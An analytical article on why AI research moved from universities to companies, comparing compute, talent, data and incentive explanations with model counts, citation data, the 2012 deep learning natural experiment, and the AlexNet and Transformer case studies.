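# The compute divide between universities and companies as evidence on what drives AI advances

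## The move of AI research from universities to companies, and four explanations

Universities and companies shared AI research fairly evenly until the early 2000s, according to Eastwood, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management. During the 2010s, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large datasets, became the leading method, and companies took over building landmark models. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, which are roughly those with a state-of-the-art result, historical importance, many citations or wide use. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that university labs made about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models of the early 2010s and about 10% of those of the early 2020s. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 notable models from companies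 and one from a university.

Companies now dominate foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Academics seldom build the leading ones, but they still publish more papers about foundation models than companies do. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counted 4,851 such papers from universities between 2022 and 2024, and 1,425 from companies.

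Explanations of the move fall into four groups. AI research may have moved to companies because they had the computing power, hired the researchers, held the data, or rewarded and organised the work in a way that universities did not.

### Compute and where it goes

Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI models, and the compute divide is the gap between how much of it university and company researchers have. Researchers measure the compute for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Most of the work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

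GPU-hours are simple to convert into FLOP. An Nvidia H800 chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Real training runs fall well short of that, partly because chips wait for data and for one another. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that runs reach 15% to 35% of the maximum during pre-training. This is the first and usually longest stage, in which developers train a model on a large general dataset. At those rates, a GPU-hour yields between 0.5 and 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Denain and Wu put its rental price at $1.50 to $3.00.

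A published figure for a model's training compute normally covers only the final training run. Companies also spend a great deal on experiment compute, which they use beforehand for smaller trial runs, tests of ideas that fail, and whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The remainder also includes the generation of synthetic training data. Because these are shares of spending and chips stand idle more often during experiments, the final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

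University papers also underreport the compute used for experiments. Hao and colleagues compared the published GPU count with the first author's account for 140 papers, and in 46% of them the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some authors said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the final version.

### The four explanations and what each predicts

The compute explanation is that better models came to require larger training runs, which universities could not afford. Stanford HAI notes that in the same week that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100 chips, then Nvidia's best, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. If compute is the main reason for the move, a university that receives a lot of it should fairly soon produce work it could not produce before, and the gains should be largest in the fields that use the most computation.

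Universities have been through a compute shortage before. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) traced the arrival of the first digital computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. The machines were so expensive that similar universities acquired them years apart, so early and late adopters can be compared. In the physical and social sciences, publications rose by about 31% in subfields that had relied heavily on manual calculation before 1945 and by about 17% in those that had hardly used it. Most of the gains came within a decade. But all these universities eventually got similar computers, while no university today is about to get computing power on Meta's scale. Even Harvard's Kempner Institute, one of the best-equipped academic groups, announced an expansion to only 1,144 GPUs.

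The talent explanation holds that AI advances depend more on skilled researchers than on the machines they use. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* stresses that much of the know-how in deep learning is tacit, meaning that researchers have it but nobody has written it down. Companies hired many of those researchers, including nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020. If the talent explanation is right, landmark results should follow individuals. A department that loses its best people should decline even in research that needs little hardware, and giving it more chips should help little. However, talent and compute overlap, because running thousands of chips together is itself a skill. Besiroglu and colleagues list the lack of engineers with that skill among the reasons for the compute divide.

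The third possible explanation is data. Companies with billions of users collect more of it than any university can. Brookings gives the example of WhatsApp, whose users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. If private data explains the companies' lead, that lead should be largest where the useful data is private, and universities should still be able to compete where it is public. The release of a good open dataset should also let universities compete again in areas they had left.

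Incentives and team organisation are harder to measure, so they are easy to leave out. Universities reward papers and train PhD students, who mostly work alone or in small groups. A company can put fifty people on one system for two years without needing the work to produce theses. In an interview for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), one participant said that PhD students are there to solve research problems and that "the engineering work is additional work". The interviews concern projects with charities and public bodies, but the complaint applies at least as much to training a large model. The typical scale of published work, academic and otherwise, also fits this explanation. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs and five authors per accepted paper on foundation models.

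Another possible explanation is that universities have different aims from companies. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that company teams were more cited and produced more state-of-the-art models, while university teams produced significantly more novel work. A count of landmark models reflects state-of-the-art results but not novelty. If this explanation is right, a university with plenty of compute and good researchers would still produce papers rather than landmark models unless it changed its rules. *Choose Your Weapon* (2023) argues for such a change. Its proposals include no longer making grant funding a condition for hiring and promotion, in the hope that academics would then pool their money and build large open models of their own.

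The predictions come apart most clearly in three situations.

| Main cause | A university receives a lot of compute | A company team works with public data and modest hardware | A good dataset becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | It soon builds landmark models | It has no special advantage | Little changes |
| Talent | Little changes unless it also has the people | It wins if its people are the best | Little changes |
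| Data | Little changes | It has no special advantage | Universities catch up |
| Incentives and team organisation | It publishes more papers but builds few landmark models | It can win by putting a whole team on one goal | Companies still build the leading systems with it |

Real cases often fit more than one explanation. A company that succeeds with public data and modest hardware is evidence against both compute and data as the main cause, but its success could still come from its people or from how it organised them. Seeing the same people work under different rules would help tell those two apart.

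### Why the shift alone fits all four

Companies gained chips, researchers and data during the same years, largely because they had the money to pay for all three. Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on its laboratory DeepMind in 2019, which Brookings compares with the $1.5 billion that US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021. Researchers also go where the chips are, and companies buy more chips once they have researchers who can use them. A chart of landmark models by sector would therefore look much the same whichever input had caused the advances.

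A toy formula makes the difficulty exact. Let the quality of a lab's best model be

Q = C^0.5 × L^0.5

where C is its compute and L the number of its researchers. Suppose a company raises its compute a hundredfold and keeps the same staff. Quality rises by 100^0.5, which is 10. Now suppose that it raises compute and staff tenfold each. Quality rises by 10^0.5 × 10^0.5, which is 10 again. An observer who sees only that the models became ten times better cannot tell which of these happened. A hundred times the staff with the same old machines would also have given 10.

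Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models AI progress as a Cobb-Douglas function of computing capital and the number of researchers, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses the same form for compute and scientists. The two inputs are complements in this function, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. An extra chip adds more to a lab of a hundred researchers than to a lab of one. It may therefore be impossible to separate the contributions of compute and talent, just as it is impossible to say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

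The toy formula is the Cobb-Douglas case of a more general one with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace researchers with compute or the reverse. Cobb-Douglas assumes that σ is 1. With equal weights on the two inputs, a hundredfold increase in compute alone multiplies quality by 10 when σ is 1, by about 30 when σ is 2, and by just under 2 when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, no amount of extra compute would more than double quality, because the lab runs out of people to use the machines. Many economists use the term "gross complements" only for values of σ below 1, a stricter sense than the one above.

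Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 data points on the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated raw compute as the input, they got 2.58, which makes compute and researchers easy substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, they got a value statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes compute and researchers almost perfect complements. The second estimate depends on a rough assumption that research compute was always one third of training compute, which means the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably call the findings inconclusive.

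### How a high bar exaggerates a gap

Counting landmarks has a separate problem that would remain even if everyone agreed about the inputs. A landmark is by definition an extreme result, and small differences in the average become large differences at the extremes.

Suppose that universities and companies each make 10,000 attempts at a new model. The quality of the attempts is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, but the company average is one standard deviation higher. A randomly chosen university attempt then beats a randomly chosen company attempt about a quarter of the time. If a model counts as a landmark only when it lies at least three standard deviations above the university mean, about 13 or 14 university attempts qualify. That threshold is only two standard deviations above the company mean, so about 228 company attempts qualify. Universities therefore produce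 about 6% of the landmarks, although they make half of the attempts.

The universities' share of landmarks depends as much on how high the bar for a landmark is as on the gap in average quality. Universities would have 24% of the landmarks if the bar were one standard deviation above the university mean, but about 2% if it were four standard deviations above. Their share can therefore fall steeply over time just because the bar rises, even if the gap stays the same.

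The gap of one standard deviation in the example could come from compute, better staff or private data. Universities would also have about 6% if they were as good as companies but companies made 17 times as many attempts. In that case, the cause would be that academics had mostly stopped trying. So the academic share could collapse even if the average university attempt were equal to or only modestly worse than the average company attempt.

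### Three claims about compute

People who say that AI research depends on compute may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

One claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that building the best models takes a lot of compute. When Besiroglu and colleagues wrote their paper, the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of proteins. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but still used less than 1% of the compute that went into the largest company model.

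A separate claim is that finding new ideas takes a lot of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half of them could have been developed under a cap of eight H100 GPUs, which is within the reach of many university groups. Among the ideas that did use significant resources, the requirements doubled every year. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that a lab may need little compute to come up with an idea but large experiments to learn whether it still works at scale.

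Citations show a similar pattern, though they measure influence rather than invention. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing. Among those that reported enough about their hardware, a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citation rank. This probably understates the connection, because the measure covers the largest set of chips a paper mentions but not how long they ran. Many such papers also start from a model that a company has already trained, and their figures leave out the compute used to train it.

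The last claim is that a lab would now raise output most by spending its next dollar on compute. Economists would call compute the binding constraint. This can be true of one lab and not another, even if compute is essential to both. In the toy formula, with both inputs measured in money, a university group that spends $1 million on salaries and $10,000 on compute would gain a hundred times as much by spending its next dollar on compute as on salaries. A company that spends equal sums on both would gain the same either way, so compute is not its binding constraint.

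The best test of this claim comes from scientific computing. XSEDE, a programme of the US National Science Foundation, gave academics time on supercomputers. A committee judged how much each project needed without regard to supply, and a formula then cut the awards to fit what was available that quarter. The size of a cut therefore had little to do with the project's merit. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, used these cuts to compare 711 projects and found that 10% more compute led to 15% more papers. The toy formula would predict about 5%. The extra compute also moved researchers towards newer and less popular topics, and their papers drew fewer citations. A shortage of compute was therefore holding these academics back, but they had all applied for supercomputer time, so the result may not hold for AI researchers at large. In *Resource Democratization*,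 a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents worried more about talent and data than about compute.

When governments buy chips for academics, they act on the claim that additional spending on compute would help academic research. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Advocates of such programmes often cite the cost of training a leading model, but that cost is evidence for a different claim from the one the programmes rely on.

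The question also matters to forecasters, because if compute limits AI progress, they can project that progress from spending on hardware, which is much easier to observe than the arrival of good ideas. Epoch AI states the premise in *AI scaling*: "The story of AI progress is dominated by scale." For such a projection, forecasters can use the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Publications* for November 2026, which report that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

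*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger savings in larger training runs, so part of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may come from growth in compute. Algorithms that improve models without new hardware may therefore weaken the compute divide as evidence less than one would think.

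A forecaster who looks only at compute can be misled because other inputs were growing at the same time. Suppose the toy formula is true, compute grows fourfold every year, and staff doubles every year. Quality then rises by a factor of 2.8 each year. The forecaster will credit all of that to hardware and expect it to continue for as long as the spending does. If hiring then stops while the spending goes on, quality only doubles each year. After five years, the forecast is a 181-fold improvement, but the actual improvement is 32-fold.

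## Counts of notable models and papers, 2010 to 2025

How far companies have taken over AI research depends on what is counted. Companies build nearly all of the largest models and hold most benchmark records. Universities still write most of the papers, and companies have recently written fewer of the most cited ones.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Company share of the ten largest models | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
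| University share of notable models in the top quarter by training compute | about 65% in the early 2010s | about 10% in the early 2020s |
| Share of the time that a company, alone or with a university, held a benchmark record | 62% before 2017 | 91% from 2020 |
| Share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
| Company papers among the year's 100 most cited | 17 in 2021 | 6 in 2024 |

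The figures for the ten largest models are three-year averages. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. A benchmark is a standard test on which developers compare models. The shift towards companies is largest on the measures most closely tied to compute. Compute may have driven this shift, or these measures may just reflect who has the most compute.

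### Models and benchmarks

Besiroglu and colleagues began with about 650 notable models. They removed those that qualified only through wide use or prominent deployment, because a company can offer a model to its existing customers and a university usually cannot. From the rest, they kept the quarter that used the most training compute relative to other models from the same period. The university share of this group fell from 65% to 10%. Company-only teams have dominated the group since 2017 and built about 81% of its models in 2022. Joint teams have built about 20% since 2012, up from less than 10% in the early 2000s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

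Any ranking of models by training compute favours the organisations that spend the most on compute. Even if extra compute did nothing to improve a model, the organisations with the most chips would still build the most compute-intensive models, and a chart of those models would show companies taking over from universities. The term "frontier model" can have the same problem, since Epoch AI applies it to any model that was among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

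The trend is still informative because the method did not guarantee that companies would lead, and in the early 2010s they did not. The series therefore shows roughly when the compute divide opened, but not whether the divide caused the important advances to move to companies.

The shift to companies also appears in benchmark records, which are a fairer test than ranking models by compute because a small model can hold a record. The figures in the table cover 20 benchmarks, in areas from image recognition and machine translation to robotics. Universities working alone held the record 38% of the time before 2017 and 9% of the time from 2020. In sentiment analysis, where a model judges the emotional tone of a text, they led 77% of the time until 2017 and never from 2020 to around the start of 2023, when the series ends.

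Benchmark records are also a biased measure, because a team can often set one with a small improvement on a familiar problem. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that such improvements interest companies more than academics, who look for new scientific insights. Some of the universities' decline on benchmarks may therefore reflect what they choose to work on.

Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025: 87 from companies, one from a university, five from joint teams and two from other organisations. Universities took part in more of them than this breakdown shows. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model counts as joint only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so a model with one academic author in five counts as a company model. In Stanford HAI's count by organisation, Tsinghua University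 has four notable models for 2025 and the University of Illinois has three. Our World in Data updated its series on 26 November 2026, but the data for 2026 are incomplete.

### What counts as a notable model

Stanford HAI takes its list of models from Epoch AI, whose staff choose them by hand. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
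- historical significance
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater

Staff can also add a model that they judge to be equally notable.

The conditions on cost and users favour companies, regardless of what a model contributes to research. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1 million buys 333,000 to 667,000 GPU-hours. The Kempner Institute would have to run all 1,144 of its planned GPUs for 12 to 24 days to use that many GPU-hours on one model.

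The cost condition is also fairly new and does not appear in the criteria that Besiroglu and colleagues gave for their data in 2024. The citation threshold has changed too. It was 1,000 in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. The university share of 65% in the early 2010s and the single university model of 2025 are not part of the same series, because they rest on different criteria and the older figure covers only the most compute-intensive quarter of models.

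Counting models as notable because of their cost could greatly reduce the university share. Suppose universities build ten record-setting models a year, and companies build ten as well, plus another 60 that qualify only by cost. The university share is 50% without the cost condition and 12.5% with it, although the research is the same. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that costs millions of dollars often sets a record too.

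The counts for the most recent years also put universities at a disadvantage. A university model may need years to collect 5,000 citations, while an expensive company model qualifies on the day it comes out. Epoch AI usually adds the most prominent releases within days but may take months to add others. These late additions can raise the counts substantially. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China for 2024. The 2026 edition gives 50 and 30 for 2025 and describes both as declines, so the 2024 figures must have risen above 50 and 30. The 2025 count of one university model may well rise too, but it is very unlikely to rise enough to change the overall comparison with companies.

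### Papers and citations

Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2013. Of those with a known affiliation, 68.1% came from universities, 12.4% from government institutions and 11.5% from companies. Counting publications favours universities as much as listing the largest models favours companies. Academics need publications to get hired and promoted, and the count gives an unread paper the same weight as the one that introduced the Transformer.

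The 100 most cited papers of each year make a better comparison. Companies produced 17 of these papers in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. Joint papers by companies and universities are in a separate category, so Google can appear on seven of the top papers of 2024 even though the total for all companies is six. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a shift from company papers to joint ones. Papers also accumulate citations slowly, so the ranking for 2024 will change.

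Companies probably did not lose their places in the top 100 just by writing fewer papers. If a company paper's odds of reaching the top 100, relative to other papers, had stayed the same, companies would have had to write nearly 30% of all AI papers in 2021 to fall from 17 places to six. Stanford HAI reports no such drop in their share. If joint papers and citation delays do not explain the decline, either companies' published work has become less influential or they have stopped publishing their most influential work.

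*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* found that company papers have generally drawn more citations than university papers. A sudden loss of quality after 2022 is therefore less plausible than a change in what companies publish.

Conference papers show the same pattern. The 38% in the table is for 2020, close to the peak. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined, but was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. The share of papers at top AI conferences funded by large technology companies also rose and then fell, from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation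 Impact* (2025).

Papers with a company co-author often have a university co-author too. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that joint papers have become much more common at leading conferences since about 2010. The company share of papers can therefore rise without the university share falling.

Company research is also concentrated in a few firms. In Hao and colleagues' data on foundation models, 611 universities and other academic institutions published an average of 7.9 papers each between 2022 and 2024, and 163 companies published an average of 8.7. Google and Microsoft each published more than any university. Universities published more in total because there are so many of them.

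### Hardware and compute-related words

Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for the compute divide in ordinary research papers. At the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of university teams. Around 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped university team.

The number of papers in this comparison is unclear. The chart caption gives 2,333, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, from which the researchers could infer the training compute of 109 models. The larger figure is probably the size of the whole conference, because they also report that 65 papers on BERT, a language model from Google, made up about 3% of the conference's papers. If so, the comparison covers at most 519 papers and perhaps only 109. It also covers only the peak speed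 of the machines, not how long each team ran them.

Other comparisons give very different gaps. In image classification, the average company model of 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as the average university model. Yet Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU numbers between university and company papers on foundation models. Only 16.5% of those papers reported the number of GPUs used. Companies also probably never submitted many of their largest projects to a conference, so a comparison of published papers could miss most of the compute divide.

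Besiroglu and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly papers, to test whether academics leave fields that need more compute. They counted words such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "expensive" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, covering the 25 largest topics in machine learning. The share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73% where such words became 10% more common. The fall was 2.76% in language modelling and 2.18% in machine translation.

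The choice of words is a problem because the researchers drew them from the abstracts of models that had used at least 10^19 FLOP, and by then companies were building most of the very large models. The list includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "GShard", the names of systems from OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. A topic can therefore score highly because company researchers write about it, regardless of how much compute it needs. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the result holds under reasonable changes to the list, which reduces this concern.

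Compute needs may have risen first and driven academics out of a topic, or companies may have entered the topic before that because it was profitable, and brought their machines with them. Compute-related words grew by 33.0% in company abstracts and by 17.8% in academic ones, which would be expected under either explanation.

### What companies no longer disclose

All these counts depend on what developers make public. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and four with open-source code. In 2020, about as many models came with open-source code as without training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

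When a developer does not report training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware or from the model's design and training data. If it cannot do that, it may infer the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Estimates based on benchmark scores cannot be used to test whether more compute produces better models, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

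Companies have also been less willing than universities to share the code behind their papers, at least in one small sample. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 565 NeurIPS papers at random and found that 94 presented new models. Code had been released for 69 of those. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with other factors, and adjusted for the year and the number of authors.

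Code was released for 81.4% of the papers written entirely by academics. The odds of release for papers written entirely by company researchers were about 22% as high, which implies a release rate of about 49%, or about 32 percentage points lower. With only 94 papers, this estimate is very imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the company rate of about 19% to about 80%, and the upper end is almost the same as the academic rate.

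Coakley and colleagues had far more data and reached a different result. They checked whether each paper provided seven things that help others reproduce it, including code, data and a description of the hardware. Academic papers did better until 2017, but company papers have done better since 2018. Over the whole period, company papers did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could easily be chance. The method records only whether a paper mentions these things, so a link to half the code counts as much as a link to all of it.

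If companies now publish only what they can share without harming their business, their papers can be as open as academic ones even as they become more secretive about their models. Similarly, Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies hold back the work closest to their products, and that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds.

If that is right, paper counts since about 2020 understate how much research companies do, and the fall from 17 top papers to six is weak evidence that academics are catching up. Model counts probably understate company research too. Epoch AI includes only models with reliable documentation, so its list omits any model that a company uses internally and never describes.

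### The 2012 shock

The studies discussed so far compare shares over time, while compute, hiring and data were all changing. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to isolate a cause. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet image recognition contest. Few people had expected GPUs to make neural networks work so well. Ahmed and Wahed argue that companies and universities could not have changed their publishing in anticipation, so the contest can serve as a natural experiment.

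For "The De-democratization of AI" (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were in AI, which deep learning transformed. The other 47 were in fields that deep learning had affected much less, such as software engineering, mobile computing and the theory of algorithms. For each conference and year, Ahmed and Wahed counted the papers with at least one author from a given group, such as large technology companies or the 50 top-ranked universities.

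Ahmed and Wahed then estimated how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the shock. A simple before-and-after comparison with the other conferences would have required both sets to follow parallel trends before 2012. They could not confirm this, so they used a synthetic control. In its basic form, this method combines several unaffected conferences into an artificial one that matches the affected conference in the years before the shock.

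Suppose that, before 2012, an AI conference's count of company papers was always close to 60% of conference A's count plus 40% of conference B's. If A has 50 company papers in 2016 and B has 25, the predicted count for the AI conference is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40. If the actual count is 90, the estimated effect is 50 papers.

Ahmed and Wahed used a generalised version, which estimates the trends the other conferences share and how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012. They also adjusted for the total number of papers at each conference, so the effects are in addition to what the growth of AI conferences alone would predict.

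| Group | Estimated effect, in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 |
| Large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Other large companies | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

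The groups overlap because a joint paper counts once for each group with an author on it. Companies published about 41 extra papers a year with universities and about eight alone. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, companies gained 26 papers per conference a year and the top 50 universities gained 18. The other four groups of universities together lost 31, so the universities in the study had a net loss of about 13.

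Several checks support the estimates. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they treated two software engineering conferences as if the shock had hit them, or when they moved the shock to 2009. The results were similar when they replaced the 2018 university ranking with one from 2011, before deep learning could have affected it. Without the ten largest technology companies, the effect for companies fell by more than half but was still about 20 papers.

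The timing also fits an explanation based on compute. For large technology companies, the effect was small until 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. OpenAI found that training on GPUs was uncommon before 2014 and that much larger training runs became possible from 2016.

The method may exaggerate the effect, because companies could have moved researchers from other fields into AI. If a company publishes ten more papers at AI conferences and ten fewer elsewhere, the actual number of AI papers rises while the predicted number falls. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this problem but reply that companies were cutting back on published research in general.

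Taken at face value, Ahmed and Wahed's study identifies the effect of the rise of deep learning on who published at AI conferences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compute. After 2012, a research group needed GPUs, large datasets and people who knew how to train neural networks. Ahmed and Wahed write that skilled people matter more in deep learning than in other areas of computer science because so much of the know-how is tacit. Companies were hiring many of those people from universities in the same years. Because deep learning raised demand for both talent and compute, the comparison with other conferences captures the two effects together.

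The results for universities suggest that talent mattered a good deal. Ahmed and Wahed say that elite and mid-ranked universities alike lacked compute and large datasets, yet the elite ones gained 40 papers per conference while those ranked 201 to 300 lost 14. Compute alone does not easily explain this gap. Elite universities had more of the researchers who understood deep learning, and companies with chips and data wanted to work with them. Companies wrote about 26 of their extra papers with the top 50 universities and only four with those ranked 301 to 500. Access to compute may still have played a part, but if so, universities got it through their researchers.

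The other large companies, which were outside the technology sector, could have afforded GPUs but gained nothing. This result fits either explanation. They may have lacked computing infrastructure, deep learning researchers, or any reason to publish in AI.

As further evidence for the role of compute, Ahmed and Wahed compared the vocabulary of abstracts at AAAI, one of the ten AI conferences, between 2012 and 2018. Technology companies and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about computational cost and older methods, such as support vector machines. Lower-ranked universities would show this pattern if they could not afford GPUs, but also if they had nobody who knew deep learning, since their researchers would then keep to the methods they knew.

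They also ran a regression on OpenAI's estimates of the compute used by each year's best-known models. After 2012, an increase of one standard deviation in that figure was associated with 29 more company papers per conference a year and four more from elite universities. But the regression uses the same compute figure for every institution in a given year, so it doesn't show how much compute any of them had. Any other quantity that rose steeply in AI after 2012, such as the pay of deep learning researchers, might have fitted the data about as well.

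## AlexNet in 2012 and the Transformer in 2017

AlexNet, from a university, and the Transformer, from a company, are probably the best-known results from before and after AI research shifted toward industry. Both teams used public data and hardware that fits in a single machine, and their papers contain enough detail to estimate what the training runs cost.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built the image recognition network AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts that Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards. The cards were GTX 580s, a consumer model that cost about $500 each at launch.

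The images came from ImageNet, a public dataset that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li began in 2006. Her team collected pictures from the web and paid online workers to label them. In 2010 an annual contest began, using about 1.2 million of the pictures in 1,000 categories. For the first two years the best entries improved only slightly, so a good public dataset was not enough by itself.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images. Their system's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of the contest's test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, so it took several times as much compute as the single run that people usually cite. But one network had an error rate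 of about 18.2% and would still have won easily.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which detects small visual patterns such as edges and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. Such networks were decades old, and in 2011 a Swiss lab had already won four image contests with one that ran on GPUs, though on smaller datasets. Krizhevsky and colleagues made the method work on a million detailed photographs. They wrote fast GPU code and split the network across two cards because it didn't fit in the 3 GB of memory on one. They also used a simple artificial neuron that outputs zero for any negative input and passes any other input on unchanged. In a smaller test, a network of these neurons learned six times faster than one with standard neurons. To stop the network from memorising its training images, they added shifted and mirrored copies of the images and switched off half the neurons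 in two layers at random during training.

Compute was essential to AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that convolutional networks had required too much compute to use on high-resolution images at scale, and that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". But anyone with $1,000 could buy the compute they used, so although AlexNet is strong evidence that compute matters, it is no evidence that the compute divide mattered in 2012.

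### The Transformer

Eight researchers, one of them an intern from the University of Toronto, developed the Transformer at Google. They tested it on machine translation with the public WMT 2014 datasets, which have about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French pairs. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes training models of two sizes on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model took 12 hours and the big one 3.5 days.

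Most leading translation systems of the time were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Each step has to wait for the one before, so a GPU cannot work on all the words at once. The Transformer compares every word with every other word in parallel, with an operation known as attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists for the whole sentence. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. The network divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, because very large scores can stall training. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values.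 If the weights for "it" are 0.7 on "dog", 0.2 on "chased" and 0.1 on "it", the new representation of "it" consists mostly of the value for "dog".

Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal had already added attention to recurrent networks in 2014. Vaswani and colleagues showed that a translation system could do without the recurrent part. Removing it also saves computation on short texts. For a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers, the work grows with n²d in an attention layer and with nd² in a recurrent layer. With 50 words and the base model's 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth of the operations.

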